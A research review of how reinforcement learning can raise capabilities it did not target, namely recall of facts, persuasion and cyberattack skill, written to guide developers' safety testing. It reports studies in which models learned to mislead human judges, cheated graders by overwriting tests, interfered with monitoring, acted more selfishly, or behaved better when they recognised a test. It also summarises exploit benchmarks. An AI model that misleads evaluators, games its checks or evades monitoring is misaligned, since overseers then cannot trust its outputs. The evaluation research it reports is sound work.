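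These pairs do not isolate the effect of RL, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the two models may differ in several stages of training. The largest of the eight gaps, 26.8 points, is between the thinking and non-thinking modes of a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Reasoning before answering can evidently produce a gap of that size without any difference in training.

The reasoning models did not do better on every test. In one, the models had to trace two patent codes back to the category they share. V3 reproduced the shortest paths more accurately than R1 (a score of 0.865 against 0.725), and R1 did better only when the paths totalled four steps or more. There were only 20 questions at each length, so the length at which R1 overtakes V3 is uncertain.

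### Training on some facts and testing others

To isolate the effect of RL, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. They wanted to train a model on facts it had never seen and test it on facts it had stored but could not recall. As a rough guide to what the model had seen, they counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, a large public text collection. The 731 training questions had a count of zero, and the 208 test questions had counts above 100. Qwen3-8B had answered all of them wrongly in three separate runs.

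GRPO on the training questions raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same data raised it to only 0.96%. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy was 7.05% with GRPO and 0.64% with SFT. The test facts did not appear in the training questions, so RL most likely improved access to facts the models already had.

Most of this gain came from repeatedly sampling answers from the current version of the model. When the researchers sampled answers once from the original model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, accuracy reached 2.40%. When they repeated this cycle, sampling new answers from the updated model for every batch, it reached 9.62%, one question short of the GRPO result. A developer could therefore get much the same gain from a method it calls fine-tuning, and a rule that requires new tests only after "RL" would not cover it.

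The experiment is small, and the 10.1% is only 21 of 208 test questions. The starting score was zero because the researchers chose questions the model had failed three times. It may have answered some correctly on a later try by luck, although the SFT result suggests that luck accounts for few of the 21. The training and test facts were also more alike than they might appear, since the training questions all asked for the director, screenwriter, producer, author or genre of a work, and 100 of the test questions asked for a composer.

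Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found larger gains in a setting without reasoning. They rewarded three instruction-tuned models for short, correct answers to factual questions, and removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training data. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after RL.

| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
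|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain across the four question sets was about 27%. Excluding SimpleQA, a set of especially hard questions on which the models made no meaningful progress, the average was about 36%, or 10 percentage points. The models probably failed to improve on SimpleQA because they rarely answered correctly, so RL had few successes to reinforce.

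Some of the measured gain may reflect clearer answers rather than better recall. Another language model graded the answers, and the team compared its grades with human ones on 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The grader accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, a gain of 14 points, while people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. These samples are too small to correct the main results, but the real gains may have been somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

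After RL, the models did about as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 attempts before it. The gap between the original and trained models was much smaller at 256 attempts, so RL had mostly made rare correct answers likely. This matters more for dangerous facts than for hacking, because someone who doesn't know a fact can't easily tell which of 32 different answers is right. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model helped only marginally, so RL made knowledge usable that had been hard to pick out from the wrong answers.

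RL also helped the models recall some facts they had seemed not to know. On questions where the original models had given no correct answer in 128 attempts, the trained models answered 6–13% correctly. On questions the originals had answered correctly 9 to 16 times, the trained models answered about 52% correctly. As in the planning experiments, repeated failure did not mean that the models lacked the ability.

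These apparently hopeless questions were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data, compared with 31% for the same number of questions that the models usually answered correctly. A developer should not assume that an RL run had little effect on recall just because the model initially scored low on the training questions, at least if it sometimes succeeded during training.

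Evidence is mixed on how far gains from recall training extend to other question sets. Yang and colleagues found that training on one question set generally improved scores on the others, except SimpleQA. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, and included some retrieved facts in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.7% to 35.3% on HotpotQA but barely changed on Natural Questions (28.7% to 28.5%), TriviaQA (51.6% to 52.0%) or PopQA (18.0% to 18.3%). Perhaps the retrieved facts taught the model to rely on the prompt instead of its memory.

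A prompt that told the untrained model to write down relevant facts before answering did better, at 34.8%, 57.4% and 19.8% on the same three sets. As with the medical codes, good prompting brought out knowledge that a plain test of the original model would have missed.

### Whether mathematics training helps recall

All the training experiments so far rewarded recall itself. They show that practice recalling some facts can help a model recall others, but not that practice on mathematics can help it recall facts.

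*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which developers train mainly on mathematics and code. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions. All four models improved on both benchmarks, by an average of 0.8 points, but three did slightly worse on mathematics with the same instruction. The models had apparently learned to reason well about mathematics by default, but not quite as well about facts.

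Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B further with RL on TriviaQA. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. When grading required the exact wording, the TriviaQA gain was 27.1 points instead of 9.9, so most of the larger gain came from phrasing answers as expected. The model's earlier RL on mathematics and code had left room for better recall. If a later run rewards factual questions, recall belongs on the list even when the starting checkpoint has already had a lot of RL.

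The closest evidence on mathematics training itself includes large losses. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares public reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions. DeepMath-Zero, made by applying RL on mathematics directly to the base model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 34.4% on TriviaQA, while the base model scored 54.5%. Applying RL directly to two other base models, on this kind of formal task, lowered their scores from 64.1% to 58.5% and from 45.4% to 15.5%. But four models trained with SFT on long reasoning before RL scored 2.2 to 4.0 points higher than their comparison models.

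None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. For example, the team compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 because the base model behind R1 was too expensive to run, and compared Qwen3-32B with itself in non-reasoning mode. So the gains may come partly from other training or simply from reasoning during the test.

DeepMath-Zero probably retained some of the facts it failed to produce. On average, its weights had changed about 40 times less than those of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that scored slightly higher on TriviaQA than its own base model. Yao and colleagues also found that in about a fifth of its wrong TriviaQA answers, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that contradicted its reasoning. If it would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, these errors would explain about 12 of the 20 lost points. The fall in its score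 is therefore weak evidence of lost capability, as is Qwen's lower ToolUse score after mathematics training.

Mathematics RL did raise scores on science and healthcare exams (GPQA and HeadQA) in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. Those exams are multiple-choice and often reward reasoning, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to produce a particular name. This difference may explain part of the conflict, but researchers have not settled it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether models trained with both SFT and RL invent more facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that RL based only on final answers tends to increase false statements during reasoning. A model could easily become both better at recalling facts and more prone to inventing them, so a rise in errors does not mean its dangerous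 knowledge has shrunk.

### Tests of biological and chemical knowledge

None of these recall experiments tested knowledge of hazardous biology or chemistry. The closest subject was medical codes, and the large differences there came from comparisons that do not isolate the effect of RL. The size of any gain on a dangerous-knowledge test is therefore uncertain. Measuring it would require running the same test, with the same prompts, on checkpoints from immediately before and after an RL run.

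Until a developer has such results, the content of the run is the best guide to what to test first. Recall of biological and chemical facts should be high on the list if the run rewarded correct answers to factual or scientific questions, or if it taught the model to reason at length for the first time. Recall is a lower priority after a mathematics run on a model that already reasons well, but automated knowledge tests are quick, so there is little reason to skip them.

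Testers should prompt the baseline checkpoint as carefully as the final model. Plain questions can greatly understate what an instruct checkpoint has stored, so testers should also let it reason, ask it to write down relevant facts first and, where the subject has a classification system, tell it to work through the levels. If these prompts bring the earlier checkpoint's recall close to the finished model's, RL has mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach. That still increases the risk from users who would not have known which prompt to use.

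The form of the questions also affects whether a test detects improved recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but no more trouble picking them from a list. A multiple-choice test may therefore credit an earlier checkpoint with knowledge it could not yet produce unaided, and so miss a later improvement. Open questions about obscure details are more likely to reveal the improvement. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Many practical laboratory details are presumably obscure.

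A fact also has to be in the model before RL can make it easier to reach. Models trained to reason could use reasoning to recover 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. If a developer has successfully removed hazardous material from the pretraining data, there should be less for RL to bring out. But a low score before RL is poor evidence that the removal worked, because a model that has stored the facts but cannot reach them would also score low.

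## Listing what may have improved: persuasion and strategic behaviour

Persuasion is harder to assess than planning or recall, because a tester has to find out whether somebody changed their mind. Rewarding a model for winning people's approval, or for persuading them, can make it more convincing, but there appears to be no controlled test of whether RL on mathematics or code does the same. RL can also change how a model tends to treat others, for example by making it more selfish, which can raise risk even if the model gains no new skill.

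### Rewarding approval

RLHF rewards answers that people are likely to approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this. They fine-tuned one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs, then trained both with PPO.

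For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, which predict human approval. The "task-specific" one was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the "general" one on chatbot users' preferences. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate evaluators who check only a few simple cases.

The team then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The table gives the percentage of judgements that were wrong and the percentage of wrong outputs that people accepted.

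| Task and reward | Judgements wrong, before RL | After RL | Wrong outputs accepted, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The question-answering model got better at inventing plausible evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote tangled, incorrect code that passed the evaluators' own tests. Each question had only two possible answers, so the evaluators did little better than guessing even before RL. The results therefore apply to people who had little chance to check what they read.

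The models also had little chance of answering correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. About 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passage. Under these conditions, sounding convincing is almost the only way for a model to earn more reward.

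The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. They also gave the full passages to both the reward model and the language model being trained. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the shortened passages restored and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the corrected model's remaining errors might still have been unusually convincing.

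Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. That fairly describes some real tasks, but it narrows the finding to tasks of that kind. RL on approval probably makes a model more misleading when the judges can't verify its answers, but the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF. A developer should put persuasion on the list if the reward came from judges who couldn't verify the model's answers, even if the model's accuracy did not change.

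### Rewarding persuasion itself

Training a model to be persuasive produces an intended gain, but the size of that gain is a useful reference point for judging spillover gains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

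The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect by an average of 2.32 points for two open Llama models. SFT on the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. On the overall trend across models, ten times as much training compute would add 1.59 points. The reward model raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

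Choosing among replies in this way leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it is elicitation, not RL. Someone with a suitable reward model could also apply it to a pre-RL checkpoint. RL against the same reward model might make the language model usually give its most persuasive replies, as RL made rare correct answers common in the recall experiments, but this study did not test that.

Greater persuasiveness came with less accuracy. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The most persuasive models and prompts produced many fact-checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims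 rather than the reason people changed their minds.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar trade-off after optimizing models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to remain truthful. A developer who rewards sales or engagement should therefore test for deception as well as persuasion.

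Current models are already very persuasive without further optimization. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits cut the model's claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

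Among people who rated their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A test right after the conversation is therefore weak evidence of lasting influence, although 1.9 points across many voters could still matter in a close election.

### Rewarding something unrelated

The 2025 political experiments also compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Based on the study's trend, achieving the same persuasion gain through scale alone would take roughly 160 times as much training compute. OpenAI's methods are not public, so the cause might be RLHF, SFT or something else, and the comparison is not evidence of spillover from narrow RL. It shows that a developer's update can change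 a model's persuasiveness by more than the researchers' deliberate attempt did.

The available comparisons of reasoning models with their predecessors provide limited evidence because they mostly measure how well models persuade other models, and they do not isolate the effect of RL. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o persuaded a small Llama model more effectively than smaller models did. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and all three are much larger than most of the others, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

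Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within the same models. On factual questions, turning reasoning on while hiding the reasoning text from the other model changed the persuasion rate by −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Sending the reasoning text along with the argument raised the rate by about 21 points on average.

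Much of that increase seems to have come from length. In a further test, persuasion succeeded 46.3% of the time without the reasoning text and 65.8% with it. The rate was 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated. Padding would presumably work less well on people. Still, if RL makes a model's visible answers longer or puts more claims in them, that is a good reason to retest persuasion, whatever subject the RL rewarded.

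RL on strategic games gives some idea of how easily social skills develop. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players hide their roles and try to influence votes. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.

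Rewarding particular skills worked better than rewarding wins. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for identifying hidden teams in Avalon raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78% during training. Rewards for influencing other players' votes also improved that skill, but less reliably. If rewarding wins in a game of deception does not reliably produce social skill, training on mathematics seems less likely to improve it much. But these were small models, and the noisy win-loss signal may have been the main obstacle.

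### Changes in what a model tends to do

RL can also change a model's choices without making it better at anything. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model was trained against a cooperative opponent and learned to defect.

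The trained model then made more selfish choices than the original in tasks it had not trained on, including the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away. Any model that can follow the rules can keep the whole sum, so the difference reflects a change in tendency rather than capability.

Reasoning models also tend to cooperate less than their non-reasoning counterparts. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a four-player public goods game. In the latter, players can put money into a pool that is doubled and divided equally, so each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor but gives two units to the group. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated.

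| Pair (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma, without | With | Public goods, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The size of the difference varies greatly, and training may not be its main cause. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to work through 15 reasoning steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% without any change to its weights. A model may also treat a one-round game as a puzzle whose correct answer is to maximize its own payoff. But selfish choices reduced earnings in repeated play, where groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points and groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning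 models often failed to sustain cooperation in a public goods game, even when players could enforce norms.

Comparing successive checkpoints helps to show which training stage changed a behaviour. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) tested seven model families as base models, after SFT, and after later training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In a donation game, at the payoffs most favourable to giving, average cooperation was 54.3% for the base models, 15.9% after SFT and 11.7% after the final stage. Most of the fall therefore happened before any RL.

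Even the fall after SFT is hard to interpret. The base models' cooperation in this game hardly changed when giving became less worthwhile, so they may have been choosing almost at random. Of the seven final stages, only DeepSeekMath-7B's was RL on mathematics, so the averages mostly describe preference training.

### Learning to exploit faulty rewards

A reward with a loophole can teach a model to look for loopholes elsewhere. In 2026, researchers used RL to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on coding tasks where the models could cheat the grading, for example by overwriting the tests. Both models then cheated more often on tasks they had not seen, especially other coding tasks and tasks with an obvious score. But on six tests of broader misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, they scored close to zero before and after training. The exception was a test of interfering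 with monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed before and after training.

Anthropic had earlier found much broader misalignment after similar training on its own coding tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic had first trained its model on documents about the exploits, which may have linked cheating with a generally malicious character. The 2026 training may also have been too short or too focused on software to produce a broader change.

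*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits models learned in four deliberately flawed environments transferred to other settings "in structured but limited ways". Scores on the intended tasks sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only those scores could miss the change.

These results are compatible with the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The selfishness in that experiment spread to other tests of how a model treats its own interests and other people's, while the cheating spread mainly to tasks where cheating was possible. The most useful tests after a run are therefore probably ones that resemble the weaknesses of its reward. Beneficial traits can spread too. OpenAI reports that RL on realistic scenarios that reward them improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training.

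### Testing skill and tendency separately

A changed tendency raises risk because harm depends on how often a model tries something as well as on how often it succeeds:

expected harmful acts = opportunities × P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose an agent has a million opportunities to deceive its users and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. If it tries once in 100,000 opportunities, the expected number of successful deceptions is two. If RL raises the rate of attempts to one in 1,000, the expected number rises to 200, though a capability test would still give 20%.

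To measure capability, testers tell the model to deceive or persuade and try to get its best performance, preferably from a helpful-only version. To measure tendency, they give the version users will get ordinary work in which it could deceive, and count how often it does. A helpful-only model is unsuitable for this second test because it has different tendencies by design. Measuring tendency also takes many trials. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, a test with 100 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The measured rate may still be too low if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

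Major developers have disagreed about whether to track persuasion as a dangerous capability. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. A developer that doesn't track persuasion may therefore have no result from before an RL run to compare with a new one.

Measuring the difference directly takes many conversations with people. In the 2026 comparison with elite debaters, the debaters' side alone involved 1,030 conversations, and the estimated gap was still uncertain by 1.5 points in either direction. Detecting a gain of about 2 points would probably take at least 1,000 conversations with each checkpoint. An easier first step is to have both checkpoints argue the same positions with a simulated user, then count the fact-checkable claims and check their accuracy.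 Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. If the number of claims rises sharply after RL, a study with human participants is worth running. If it stays the same, a large gain is less likely, though the model could still have become more persuasive in some other way.

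## Listing what may have improved: hacking skills after training on code

Hacking belongs on the list after almost any RL run that rewards code, because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but offered only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack. An outside researcher suspects that it had, and there is not enough public evidence to tell who is right. Anthropic later avoided hacking tasks when it trained two other models, and both could still carry out attacks in tests. This is better evidence that hacking skills can improve through other training, but the newer model was much worse than Anthropic's best model at turning security flaws into attacks.

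### Anthropic's claim and the measured gains

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's hacking skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They distinguish finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, from writing an exploit, a program that uses it. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

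Anthropic compared the two models on two tests of its own. In the first, the models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts. The second test used about 1,000 open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale, where level 5 means full control over what the program does next.

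Two academic benchmarks followed in May, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the flawed version and the patch, and has up to 300 turns to write an exploit. Programs check which of 16 abilities the exploit gives an attacker. The highest is running any code the attacker likes within V8, which is similar to taking over a browser tab.

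ExploitGym, led by the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions, tests models on 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and OSS-Fuzz projects. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run unauthorized code on the target and retrieve a secret string. Another language model judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

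These tests all concern single programs. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on a simulated attack on a whole company network. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
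|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz: crashes at the two mildest levels | about 250–275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs fully controlled | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: code execution, out of 41 bugs | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: successes with the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym: successes with any flaw, out of 898 | 36 | 226 |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
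| The Last Ones: complete takeovers, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 most at finishing an attack. It wrote about 90 times as many Firefox exploits but caused only a little over twice as many mild crashes.

Some of these figures need careful interpretation. The ExploitBench result counts a bug if any of six attempts succeeded, so it is closer to pass@6 than to pass@1. On ExploitGym, the number of successes with any flaw is a better measure of danger, because an attacker can use whichever flaw works. By that count, the gain is about sixfold rather than tenfold. ExploitGym also had several standard defences switched off, and the simulated company network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

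### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the trend had continued, some model would probably have reached Mythos Preview's level by around November 2026. The trend itself may include gains from both targeted training and spillover.

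Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit writing. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones.

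### Whether general training could have caused it

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic used RL to train Mythos directly on attacks. Millidge has no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative. Millidge argues that hacking suits RLVR well because a program can easily check whether an attack worked, there is plenty of public software to practise on, and Anthropic already had sealed-off environments for coding tasks. The gains also look targeted to Millidge, because scores rose enormously on hacking, substantially on software engineering and less in most other areas, whereas more pretraining usually brings broad but modest gains.

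This pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a moderate general improvement can greatly increase success on tasks with many steps. If an attack has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt, then

P(complete attack) = p^n

For a ten-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 70% to 90% raises the chance of completing the attack from about 3% to 35%. A test that counts only complete attacks would show a sudden leap, even though each step had improved by only 20 percentage points. The LessWrong essay *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* similarly describes the change in AI hacking as gradual and then sudden.

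The ExploitBench results only partly fit this simple model. Every language model tested could trigger the bugs, and models from Opus 4.6 onwards made some progress towards an exploit. But most got no further than the V8 sandbox, a defence that limits the damage a bug can do. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past it, and it did so for more than half the bugs. This looks more like gaining a particular skill than improving slightly at every step. General training might still have produced that skill, but practice on exploits would also be expected to teach it.

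Anthropic's wording could fit both accounts. A developer could reward a model for repairing security flaws, or include a few hacking puzzles in a large set of coding tasks, and still say it had not explicitly trained the model to attack. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements that help a model patch vulnerabilities also help it exploit them.

Mythos Preview also differs from Opus 4.6 in more than its RL. Millidge guesses that it is much larger, with over ten trillion weights, and that pretraining explains part of its general improvement. Anthropic's system card for the model describes the pretraining data only in general terms and mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" without listing the tasks that RL rewarded. Comparing the two finished models therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from RL, let alone from RL on code.

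### Models that Anthropic did not train on hacking

Anthropic's later models provide a better test of the claim. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July 2026, Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially on these tasks and came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to general gains.

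Opus 4.8 was already fairly capable at hacking. CyScenarioBench is a set of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular. Opus 4.8 finished 16.6% of its runs on it, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, according to figures from Anthropic that Epoch AI collected. A developer therefore can't skip hacking tests just because it excluded hacking tasks from training.

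Results from the same models are also some reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of coding and other professional work, but was far behind at writing exploits. If exploit writing followed directly from skill at code, reasoning and autonomous work, the gap should have been smaller. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Opus 5 is probably behind Mythos Preview too.

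Targeted training of the Mythos models would explain this gap, but so would a difference in size. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model on general release, and may well be smaller than the Mythos models. The evidence for spillover is fairly good for finding vulnerabilities but much less clear for exploiting them.

Even the evidence from Opus 5 doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Its hacking skill could have come from a better base model, from security writing in the pretraining data, or from imitating other models, whose text was included in the training data. The controlled studies of small models described earlier make spillover from code training plausible, but they did not test hacking.

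Developers can also try to reduce a model's hacking skills. ITPro, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce these skills specifically while training Opus 4.7. Using Opus 4.7 as the baseline could therefore exaggerate how much a later model gained from ordinary training.

### What Anthropic could disclose to settle the dispute

The most useful disclosure would be a breakdown of the tasks in Mythos Preview's RL, showing what share involved security. That share should include defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerabilities, and puzzles that reward breaking into a practice system. If no tasks involved security, the gain was not a direct result of RL on such tasks, but if many did, the gain was at least partly intended, whatever the developer meant by "explicitly".

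That list would not show whether RL was responsible. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish scores on the same hacking tests from checkpoints immediately before and after RL, with the same tools and token limits. A high score before RL would suggest that the skill came from pretraining or SFT. If the score was low before RL and high after it, and RL included no security tasks, that would be strong evidence of spillover. Anthropic saves snapshots of its models throughout training, so it may already be able to run this comparison.

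If the RL included some security tasks, it would still be unclear how much they contributed. Anthropic could find out by repeating the run without them, perhaps on a smaller model to save money. Outsiders could test Millidge's prediction that open models could reach a similar level of hacking within about a year if someone trained them directly on attacks. But success would show only that targeted RL is enough to produce the skill, not that Anthropic used it.

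Developers need new tests whatever caused a gain in hacking skill, so the dispute matters mainly for predicting which training runs will produce one. A developer who believes that only security tasks cause these gains will expect none from an ordinary coding run.

### A stronger checkpoint of the same model

Hacking skill can also change between versions of a single model. The UK AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview after its April report. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) compares the two checkpoints' results.

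| Simulation | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | not solved | 3 of 10 attempts |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

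If both checkpoints had the same success rate of about 45% on The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes about 13% of the time by chance, given only ten attempts each. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI found the same pattern on other tests, where an early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill and the version that partners received on April 7 was much stronger.

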